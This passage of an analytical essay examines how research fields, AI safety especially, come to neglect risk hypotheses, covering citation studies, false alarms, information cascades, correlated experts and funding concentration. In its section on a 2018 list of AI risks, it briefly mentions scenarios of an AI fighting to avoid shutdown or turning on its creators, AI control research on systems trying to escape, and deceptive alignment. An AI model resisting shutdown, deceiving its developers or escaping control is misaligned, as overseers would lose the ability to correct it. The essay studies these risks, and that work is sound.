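The scores form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and van Raan's own equation describes one too. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to draw the line. But Ke and colleagues excluded more than a third of the 35.2 million papers in their full database, including the most neglected ones, which nobody had ever cited.

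Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that most unnoticed articles will remain so "simply because they are not interesting". This is plausible, but citation counts can't confirm it, because an article that nobody reads may still be right.

A paper may be revived late because another field finds a use for it, even if researchers in its original field were right that it was of little use to them. Ke and colleagues found that, among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores for delayed recognition, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, for example, rose sharply a century later.

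### How good judges miss the best work

Researchers can trace what happens to papers that journals reject. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2014), Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, which accepted 62. Other journals eventually published 757 of the rejected ones. Siler, Lee and Bero concluded that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. On average, the accepted papers were cited more often than the rejected ones, and papers rejected after review were cited more often than those that editors rejected immediately.

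Yet according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Choosing 62 of the 819 published papers at random would also have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The misses are consistent with editors who were good at telling ordinary papers from weak ones but no better than chance at recognising exceptional ones.

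Publication in a famous journal also attracts citations, which makes the editors' judgement look better than it is. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study of economics journals by Card and DellaVigna that avoids some of this problem. It found that even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later got more citations. An AI safety funder could test its own judgement in a similar way by checking whether the applications it almost accepted proved more valuable than those it rejected at once.

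### What happened to the concerns experts chose

In 2009, a group of conservation experts picked 15 little-known issues that might significantly affect biodiversity worldwide. In *Ten Years On* (2019), they checked what had happened to those issues in the scientific literature and the news.

| Result after ten years | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
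| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The widespread group included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. With 11 of 15 topics having at least moderate effects, the experts seem to have chosen well, though they were judging their own choices. The review doesn't show how many important topics the experts missed, because it doesn't follow the ones they considered and left out. This is like following up only the 20 hypotheses that the field studied in the example of 200.

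Putting a question on a list doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer it. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues followed up a list that conservation scientists had drawn up in 2008. They rated each question for relevance and research effort, using the number of review articles as a rough measure of effort. They found that some questions with high relevance ratings had received relatively little study, including ones about managing freshwater ecosystems and whether conservation measures work.

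### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of cases about health and environmental dangers. The first, from 2001, contained 14 case studies, all of them misses in which authorities had early warnings and did nothing to prevent the harm. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency told contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight. That instruction is sensible for judging a case, but because the editors chose only misses, the collection can't show how often an ignored warning is correct.

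The editors looked for needless precautions and asked industry for examples, but found none suitable for the 2001 volume. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched more thoroughly in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collecting 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. They agreed with that label in only four cases: saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They concluded that the fear of false alarms was not a good reason to avoid precautionary regulation.

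However, Hansen and Tickner's definition makes false alarms hard to find. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they count a case only if a regulator acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk wasn't there. They exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Yet researchers had to run a series of large studies to refute the claim, so it would count as a false alarm for anyone deciding how to allocate research effort.

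Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that Hansen and colleagues called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. This could hide false alarms even if they were common. Whoever is right about the individual cases, 4 out of 88 is the share of alleged false alarms that Hansen and colleagues accepted as false. It can't be read as the share of all regulatory warnings that prove false, because it leaves out the warnings nobody complained about.

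It is also easier to show that a danger exists than that it doesn't. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. False risk hypotheses can therefore stay unsettled for decades, and a base rate calculated only from settled cases will probably make warnings look more reliable than they are.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur used a better design. Mazur started with 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed. He then checked, a generation later, which warnings were true. Because Mazur didn't choose the cases, he couldn't favour those that had turned out well or badly. He found that warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at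 established institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen campaigners.

### The epidemic that never came

Swine flu is the best documented of the four accepted false alarms. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and Congress provided $135 million.

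About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The flu didn't return anywhere in the world that winter.

Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, even with hindsight. The possible death toll was enormous, and several theories of the time pointed towards an epidemic. But the process had weaknesses. One member of the official vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of danger, but the minutes show no real discussion of this. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms.

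False alarms and misses are therefore equally poor guides to the quality of a decision. Research in response to a false alarm also does less harm than vaccination in response to one.

### Which base rate applies?

A neglected risk hypothesis belongs to many classes at once. It may be an uncited paper, a concern on an expert list and a warning about a new technology, and the share of ideas that prove right differs from class to class.

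| Source | Class of ideas | Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Raan | All articles from 1988 | More than 20 citations in four years, after ten years of neglect | 48 in about 1,000,000 |
| *Ten Years On* | Conservation topics that experts chose | At least moderate effects after ten years | 11 in 15 |
| Hansen and colleagues | Alleged regulatory false alarms | Accepted as real false alarms | 4 in 88 |

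This is called the reference-class problem. The critic should choose a class using only information available before the evidence cutoff. A warning in an unread blog post resembles van Raan's articles, while one shortlisted by a panel of experts is closer to the conservation topics. "Warnings that scientists later accepted" is not a fair class, because membership depends on the outcome.

A reference class that matches the hypothesis more closely usually contains fewer cases. Five of the 15 conservation topics (33%) had widespread effects, but with so few topics the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 58% (Wilson score interval). A critic should therefore try several defensible classes. If the verdict changes with the class, the base rate can't settle the matter.

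Evidence about a particular warning can raise its chance of being important well above the base rate. In the example of 200 hypotheses, suppose a detailed mechanism is five times as common among important hypotheses as among unimportant ones. An unstudied hypothesis with such a mechanism then has about a 10% chance of being important, up from 2%. The hypothesis is still probably unimportant, but that chance might justify a small investigation.

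The table also mixes different standards for being right. Citations measure interest, and people sometimes cite a paper to disagree with it. One of the sleeping beauties is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Physicists value it for drawing attention to what they now call entanglement, but most reject its conclusion. Policy attention is no better a measure of truth, since swine flu had the president's attention and the feared pandemic didn't happen. The conservation review comes closer because it assessed effects, though partly by news coverage.

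Rates for AI risk hypotheses have the same problem, because researchers can count take-up much more easily than vindication.

### An AI list from 2018

A fair count of how many neglected AI risk hypotheses proved right should start from a list written before the outcomes were known. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) is one candidate, and describes several dozen ways AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilization. A 2021 survey of researchers about AI risk scenarios is another, though it covered far fewer.

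The 2018 list is especially useful because it names dangers that the field was neglecting at the time. The table below sorts the six clearest examples and, for comparison, six others from the list. "Taken up" means that researchers now work seriously on something close to the scenario.

| Scenario | Called neglected in 2018? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer viruses with some AI attack machinery worldwide | Yes | Taken up |
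| Bioterrorists use narrow AI to design viruses | Yes | Taken up |
| A "young" AI, only slightly above human level, fights to avoid shutdown | Yes | Taken up |
| Superintelligent AIs go to war with each other | Yes | Partly taken up |
| Two benevolent AIs come into conflict | Yes | Still ignored |
| An AI that runs the world stops working | Yes | Still ignored |
| An AI turns on its creators | No | Taken up |
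| Military AI causes a global catastrophe | No | Taken up |
| Machines gradually replace people | No | Taken up |
| An AI can't prove that its improved successor will be safe | No | Mostly dropped |
| An AI works out what humanity would ideally want, with a subtle error | No | Mostly dropped |
| An alien AI attacks through a message from space | No | Still ignored |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers working on "AI control" look for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems are trying to escape or cause harm. They concentrate on systems not far beyond human ability, much like the "young" AI. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* calls deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, a key part of many accounts of how AI could become dangerous.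 Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke describe growing interest in military AI among experts from many fields. The dropped scenarios come from an older style of research. MIRI studied the mathematics of self-improving systems in the 2010s but has since turned mainly to policy and communication.

Of the six dangers that Turchin and Denkenberger called neglected, the field later took up three and part of a fourth. That is far above the rate for uncited papers and close to the rate for the conservation topics. This is probably because two people who knew the subject had already picked these six from a much longer list.

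The result depends heavily on how strictly one matches old scenarios to new research. In the 2018 virus scenario, malicious software adapted itself to many kinds of hardware, with billions of hacked robots as the extreme case. Much current work is about language models that find software flaws or help human hackers. A strict judge might say that the field has still not taken up the original hypothesis, which would lower the count to two and a half out of six. Because hindsight can affect the matching too, two people should sort the list independently.

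None of the 12 catastrophes has happened, so the count is no evidence of how many of the hypotheses are true. Eight years is also a short period of neglect, since some of the papers that Ke and colleagues studied were neglected for more than 50.

Turchin and Denkenberger's list also leaves out some scenarios because they might give terrorists ideas, as well as harms short of a global catastrophe. They expected it to miss some of the most serious dangers too. Emergent misalignment, for example, isn't on the list, and any count of neglected hypotheses will miss those that nobody wrote down.

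### Do the misses have something in common?

A field with good judgement and too few people will miss some important hypotheses, but the ones it misses should have little in common. If they all conflict with one belief the field holds, that belief is a more likely explanation for the misses than a shortage of people.

In the example of 200 hypotheses, suppose the field believes that a single AI will quickly outgrow all others, and that five of the ten important hypotheses fit this belief. If the belief had no effect on what the field studied, there would be a 5 in 210 chance, or about 2.4%, that all four misses were among the five that don't fit.

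A critic can easily cheat at this test, even without meaning to, because any four hypotheses have something in common. A critic who tries 20 unrelated traits, each of which divides the ten hypotheses in half, has about a 38% chance of finding one that seems to explain all four misses. The belief should therefore come from documents written before the cutoff, and the critic should check it against misses that weren't used to come up with it.

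Turchin and Denkenberger suggested in 2018 that wars between AIs were underexplored because most people in AI safety expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI improves itself so fast that it has no rivals. That expectation could also explain the neglect of conflict between benevolent AIs, and perhaps of AI-powered viruses and bioterrorism, since weaker systems matter less if a far stronger one is about to take over. It doesn't explain the neglect of "young" AI or of an AI that stops working, because both are compatible with a hard takeoff, so it accounts for at most four of the six neglected scenarios.

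Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already debated this belief in 2008. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention people who expected several AIs to exist but thought they would negotiate and merge, which is a separate reason to worry less about war. To show that the belief was a shared blind spot, a critic would need evidence that most people adopted it without considering the objections, and one sentence in a paper that was itself arguing that some dangers were neglected isn't enough.

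A field can reasonably reject many ideas for the same reason. A patent office can turn down every perpetual motion machine on one principle and be right each time. The principle becomes suspect only if some of the rejected machines work. But when a field relies on one assumption to set aside many hypotheses, testing that assumption is more efficient than testing the hypotheses at random. In the example, a random search would need about 36 studies to find one missed danger, whereas a single project that disproved the assumption would give the field a reason to reconsider all four.

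## How do funding and deference decide which risks get studied?

A whole field can share an assumption that only a few of its members have examined. The others may hold it out of **deference**, accepting it because someone else does, without checking the reasons. Funding can have a similar effect, since researchers who need grants tend to study what funders will pay for. If 1,000 people ignored a hypothesis, a critic should find out how many of them had considered it.

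### How a mistake spreads

In an **information cascade**, people each copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly.

In a simple model, researchers decide one after another whether to work on a hypothesis. The hypothesis is worth studying, but each researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see earlier researchers' choices but not their evidence.

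Alice goes first and has only her own evidence, so she follows it. There is a 30% chance that she wrongly rejects the hypothesis. If she does, Bob infers that her evidence was unfavourable. If his is unfavourable too, he also rejects it. If his is favourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Alice and Bob both turn the hypothesis down. Carol should then turn it down too, even if her own evidence is favourable, because the two refusals outweigh it and leave only a 43% chance that the hypothesis deserves work. Dan, who chooses next, knows that Carol would have refused whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. If Alice and Bob had made opposite choices, the two would have cancelled out and Carol would have relied on her own evidence.

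The chance that Alice and Bob both choose wrongly is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. The chance that they both choose rightly is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595. Otherwise the next two people go through the same process. The probability that the sequence settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595) = 0.247,

or about 25%. If each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, the general formula is

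(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

Copying helps each person a little, since anyone relying on their own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time. But the group wastes nearly all of its members' evidence. If 100 researchers pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 50,000 cases.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest the removal of children's tonsils as a real example. Surgeons routinely performed the operation for decades, mostly without need, though no controlled study had supported it. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, it was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. The researchers expect scientific theories to spread in a similar way. Even physicists can't check the evidence for every major theory, so a theory's success depends partly on the reputation of its early supporters.

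Because little evidence supports a cascade, a small amount of public evidence can break it. In one example, each person's evidence is right 75% of the time and 1,000 people choose in turn. The group ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time if no public evidence appears. This rises to 86% with an average of one release of public evidence along the way, and to 98% with ten.

AI safety may not produce many such releases. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the result, and found none. Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie coded them alone.

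Wrongly rejecting a hypothesis will probably also go uncorrected for longer than wrongly pursuing it. Experiments will eventually produce evidence against a hypothesis that everyone wrongly pursues, but nobody runs experiments on one that everyone rejects.

Real researchers can do better than Alice and Bob because they can explain their reasons. The model applies best when people see others' decisions but not their reasons, such as when a funder learns only that two others have declined an application.

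### How many opinions are 100 opinions?

Agreement can mislead even if nobody copies anyone. People who have read the same essays and studied under the same teachers will tend to make the same mistakes. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a method, published by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler in 1985, for calculating how many independent experts would be as informative as such a group.

Suppose *n* people each estimate something, and their errors have the same variance, σ². The correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the group's average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*. For *m* independent people, the variance would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives

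*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 30.7, so the 100 people count as about three.

| People in the group | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However large a group gets, its opinions can't count as more than 1 ÷ ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a group of 100 by 900 people adds less than a tenth of an independent opinion, while including one equally well-informed outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's adds a whole one.

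Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety. It is a correlation between errors, which is harder to observe than agreement because people also agree when they all have the right answer.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everything the community knew about when advanced AI would arrive came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", while everyone treated everyone else's forecast as independent. Hearing the same view repeatedly would then make people too confident in it.

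Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reports a survey of 91 users of two online forums where AI safety researchers gather. Asked whom they deferred to, respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common names were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in an "Open Philanthropy" cluster because their views relied on similar assumptions. Some of the field's most trusted forecasters therefore had close ties to its largest funder.

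The respondents were volunteers, and some may have exaggerated how much they thought for themselves. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to someone in a main cluster, which would mean the survey understated deference.

### Can researchers talk to each other too much?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this question with computer models in 2007 and 2010. In his models, scientists choose between an established method and a new one that may be better. Each scientist uses whichever method they think is better, and updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. When everyone talks to everyone, the community agrees faster but settles on the worse method more often.

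Suppose a new method works 55% of the time and the old one 50%. Ten researchers each try the new method ten times, and they drop it if fewer than half of the trials they know about succeed. If they share all their results, there is a 13% chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 trials will succeed, in which case all ten will drop the better method and nobody will be left testing it to discover the mistake.

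Now suppose they work in five pairs, and each pair knows only its own 20 trials. Each pair has a 25% chance of dropping the method, but there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all five do. The pairs that keep going can persuade the others later. But there is a 76% chance that at least one pair gives up too early, so the community takes longer to agree.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested Zollman's models in a 2017 paper, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, and found that the effect appears only when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, little data or a small difference between the methods. If the new method in the example worked 70% of the time, the ten researchers who shared everything would wrongly drop it only about once in 100,000 times. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor concluded that telling scientists to communicate less would be bad advice.

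Separation has drawbacks in other models too. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) used records of real social contacts and found that groups with no links between them could keep a community from reaching the right consensus. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) added a propagandist who tries to mislead policymakers. In some cases, slower agreement made the scientists more likely to be right but left the public worse off.

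In 2014, AI safety nearly met the conditions for Zollman's effect. The field had a few dozen people, little data and hypotheses that were hard to tell apart. It has since grown a lot, but evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened is still scarce.

What researchers share with each other can also affect which theory they favour. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates chemists choosing between phlogiston and oxygen as explanations of burning. Half of them see how much gas a burning substance takes up, which both theories predict equally well. The others see that it gains mass, which only the oxygen theory predicts. When the chemists share only what each theory predicts, those who see the gas continue to favour phlogiston, but both groups come to favour oxygen when the chemists also share how strongly they support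 each theory.

The chemists in this model do better by learning what others believe, but they share how confident they are, which reflects what they have seen. Alice and Bob shared only a yes or no, so the model doesn't show that deferring to answers like theirs helps. A researcher who says "I'd put it at 45%, based on one experiment" helps the field more than one who only works on something else.

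AI may become another source of shared errors. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated scientists who could explore on their own, copy a successful colleague or ask an AI system. When the AI system gave everyone the same advice, it helped only if the problem split neatly into parts and the scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise they converged too early and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each scientist helped in more situations. If most safety researchers ask the same few models which risks matter, their errors could become more correlated.

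### Who pays for AI safety research?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It gave about $400 million that year. The figures below are rough estimates, mostly from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
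| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1,780 million |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |

The totals count some money twice, because funders also give to each other. Removing the double counting would probably change Coefficient's share only slightly. The table also leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, puts Coefficient's giving since January 2024 at more than $205 million, an older and lower figure. Even if Coefficient had given only half of that in 2025, it would have been the largest funder.

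AI safety funding is growing quickly in 2026 and becoming less concentrated. Economists measure concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the funders' squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of about 1.8 funders in 2025 and will have about 2.6 in 2026 if the forecasts are right. Longview's forecast doubles its figure for the first half of the year, so the change could be smaller.

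New funders may not be independent of the old ones. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz also helped pay for Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, which could make it reluctant to investigate dangers from OpenAI's products. Macroscopic, however, has noticeably different interests, including cooperation between advanced AI systems, which is close to the scenarios of conflict between AIs that Turchin and Denkenberger called neglected in 2018.

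The largest funder's share of the money also overstates its control over small investigations. Coefficient made 226 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each. Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers choose what to fund, made 234 grants with $6 million, or about $26,000 each. A grant of that size could pay someone to look into a neglected hypothesis for a few months, but it couldn't support a team.

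### Would a second large funder help?

People who want another funder of Coefficient's size worry most about grantees who have no other source of funding. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives, and grantees' staff have asked in strategy meetings what Coefficient will think of a plan. A hypothesis that Coefficient's staff overlook may therefore get no funding. Coefficient accepts applications but usually finds its grants through its own research, so its staff's blind spots matter more. Relying on a single funder is also risky because the funder can fail. The FTX Foundation's collapse in 2022 did a lot of damage even though the foundation provided only a fairly small part of the funding.

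A calculation supports this view. If five funders judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of recognising that a neglected hypothesis deserves money, the chance that at least one recognises it is 67%.

By the same calculation, having many funders makes a harmful project more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 5% chance of backing it by mistake, five independent funders have a 23% chance that at least one of them will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a serious problem for research that could help someone build a weapon, but most investigations of a risk hypothesis would at worst waste some money. Funders can reduce the danger by sharing their assessments, though they would then judge less independently.

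Another, more practical objection is that experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder would probably hire them from existing funders and might end up sharing their opinions. If the five funders always agreed, their chance of recognising the hypothesis would stay at 20%. New funders would also make worse decisions at first and spend time coordinating. A second large funder would therefore do the most for neglected hypotheses if it hired from outside the community, even though its early grants might then be less reliable.

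### Do gatekeepers change what gets studied?

The best evidence comes from other sciences. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied research areas in the life sciences after 452 leading scientists died while still active. The scientists' collaborators published less in those areas, while people who had never worked with the scientists published a little over 8% more, and these newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

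Few of the scientists were running journals or sitting on grant panels when they died, so most newcomers had stayed away without anyone formally excluding them. But newcomers were less likely to enter a field afterward if the scientist's former collaborators still controlled journals or grants. The study shows that influential people affect who works on what, but not that the earlier work was a mistake, since a well-led field may also put off newcomers who would have added little.

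There is no comparable study of AI safety. The most detailed description of how the community works is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argue that these activities reinforce each other. The same community advises newcomers on their careers, forecasts which dangers matter, and awards prizes for work on them. An assumption could plausibly spread this way, but a description of a community can't show which hypotheses it would have studied under different conditions.

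Transformer reports that a small group of donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Applications to one of these programmes, MATS, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it now accepts almost as small a share of applicants as Harvard. The people who choose the mentors and students therefore have a lot of influence over which topics new researchers learn.

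Some researchers think funders have already distorted the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". This research tries to work out how neural networks produce their answers, and Hendrycks attributes its popularity to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to grantmakers associated with them. But researchers also had scientific reasons to study it, and Hendrycks doesn't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of funding.

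Companies can discourage research without refusing to fund it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications before publication. Researchers who expected a paper to fail this review had little reason to start the project. A historian who looks only at rejected papers would miss these projects because nobody wrote them up.

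Researchers can also neglect a subject they agree is valuable. The experts surveyed in *Studying People to Study AI* generally wanted more research with human subjects, but were held back most by a lack of time, money and access to participants. Some also mentioned tension with their mentors or institutions. If they are right about their own reasons, better arguments alone would not have changed what they studied.

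### The argument over deferring to Yudkowsky

In June 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He was partly concerned that people who are too sure of one catastrophe may neglect others, including other dangers from AI.

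Garfinkel supported this with Yudkowsky's past forecasts. In 1999, at about age 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a discovery that quickly led to an intelligence explosion. AI has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better than Yudkowsky's.

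These examples show that Yudkowsky had been confidently wrong about dramatic claims before. Garfinkel acknowledged that they were cherry-picked, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong.

Commenters disagreed about what deference is for. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people should defer to Yudkowsky mainly about which ideas to take seriously, because he had come up with many of the field's arguments before anyone else. Ngo argued that anyone who says new things on a hard subject will sometimes be wrong, while people who say little avoid a record of mistakes. He also thought that hindsight makes it hard to see how badly others would have done in Yudkowsky's place.

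Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that exact probabilities matter to people who must make decisions now. Suppose a donor is considering whether to fund work to prevent a pandemic that would end humanity. If the donor believes there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone anyway, the work is worth half as much. If the donor defers to someone who puts that chance at 99.99%, the work is worth only a ten-thousandth as much, and the donor would stop funding nearly everything except work on AI risk.

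Ngo's solution was to give each serious view of the future a share of the resources instead of averaging their probabilities. If Yudkowsky's view gets 20% of a budget, the other 80% goes to projects that make sense on other views. Shah pointed out that the size of the shares would still matter. But this approach protects neglected hypotheses better than deferring to the single most convincing person.

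Garfinkel later conceded that the essay hadn't properly defended its claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved, but stood by its evidence of overconfidence. Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky's announcement that humanity was almost certainly doomed drew a big reaction despite containing few new arguments. That is some evidence that people were responding to who said it.

Neither side settled how much deference had affected what the field studied. Many of Yudkowsky's arguments assumed that AI would improve very suddenly, and researchers could have accepted this because they trusted Yudkowsky or because they found the arguments convincing. Many researchers have since moved away from that assumption, which suggests that they were at least willing to reconsider.

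### Problems that are hard to explain

Some hypotheses are easier to fund because a busy person can understand them. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the researcher Wei Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see that it exists and matters. Dai expects them to hold back an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but to release it despite problems they don't understand. If so, solving a legible problem may do harm, because it leads them to release the system sooner, with its other problems unsolved.

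Dai also argues that problems leaders can't understand are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, who neglect them too. If so, explaining an obscure problem clearly would be almost as valuable as solving it.

The cascade model suggests why this kind of neglect might be common. In the model, consensus is least reliable on the hypotheses that people find hardest to judge. If each person's evidence is right only 55% of the time, the group settles on the wrong answer 43% of the time, compared with 6% when each person's evidence is right 90% of the time.

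One commenter doubted that leaders would stop for a problem just because they understood it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The commenter also suspected that researchers had good reasons to ignore many obscure problems, and feared that Dai's advice would draw talented people away from urgent work. Another reply was that if problems become clear only gradually, working on them may be the best way to explain them. Paul Christiano had argued earlier that researchers sometimes need to solve an easily understood problem before they can make progress on an obscure one.

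Dai's argument gives critics a reason to check whether a neglected hypothesis was hard to explain, but bad ideas can be hard to explain too, so this doesn't settle whether the hypothesis deserved work. Stronger evidence would be people who spent a week on the hypothesis rating it much higher than people who spent ten minutes. In that case, funders with only ten minutes per application would have systematically passed over good work.

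### In defence of deference

A field couldn't function without deference. If it took a month to check one hypothesis properly, checking 200 would take one person almost 17 years. A researcher who trusts colleagues about most hypotheses can spend that time on a single hypothesis. Even in the cascade, people who follow others are right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for those who rely on their own evidence.

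*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) finds that pressure to conform can make a simulated community agree faster with little effect on whether it is right, but only in special circumstances. In some networks, conformity helps because different opinions last longer. The outcome depends on who is connected to whom.

A large funder can also make a field more varied. It can pay for teams with opposing views and support an unpopular subject for years without needing quick results. Like the head of a laboratory in Kitcher's example, it can move a whole group to a new topic at once, which a small fund may be unable to afford. Critics should therefore look at which projects a funder supported as well as how much of the field's money it controlled.

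Deferring can also lead people to the right answer. Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter on Clarke's 2022 essay, remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. Almost none could explain why. They had heard it from people they trusted, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later, so Hassabis was right, although their agreement added no evidence beyond his opinion.

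A critic who shows that a field neglected a hypothesis because of social influence has therefore shown only that the field's agreement was weak evidence that the hypothesis didn't deserve work. In the cascade, refusals by 1,000 people justify 75% confidence in that conclusion, the same as refusals by Alice and Bob alone. The critic can fairly object if the field was 99% confident because so many people agreed. To show that the neglect was unreasonable, the critic still has to compare the hypothesis with what people worked on instead.

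### Separating evidence from influence

Dates are the most useful records for working out whether evidence or funding came first. If a surprising result appeared in January, researchers without special funding started work on it in March and the first grants followed in June, the evidence probably came first. Funding probably did if a funder called for proposals in January, before any new result had appeared, and the papers came out in autumn. Publication dates alone can mislead because researchers often share results privately for months before publishing them, so a historian should also look at drafts, grant applications and the minutes of funders' meetings.

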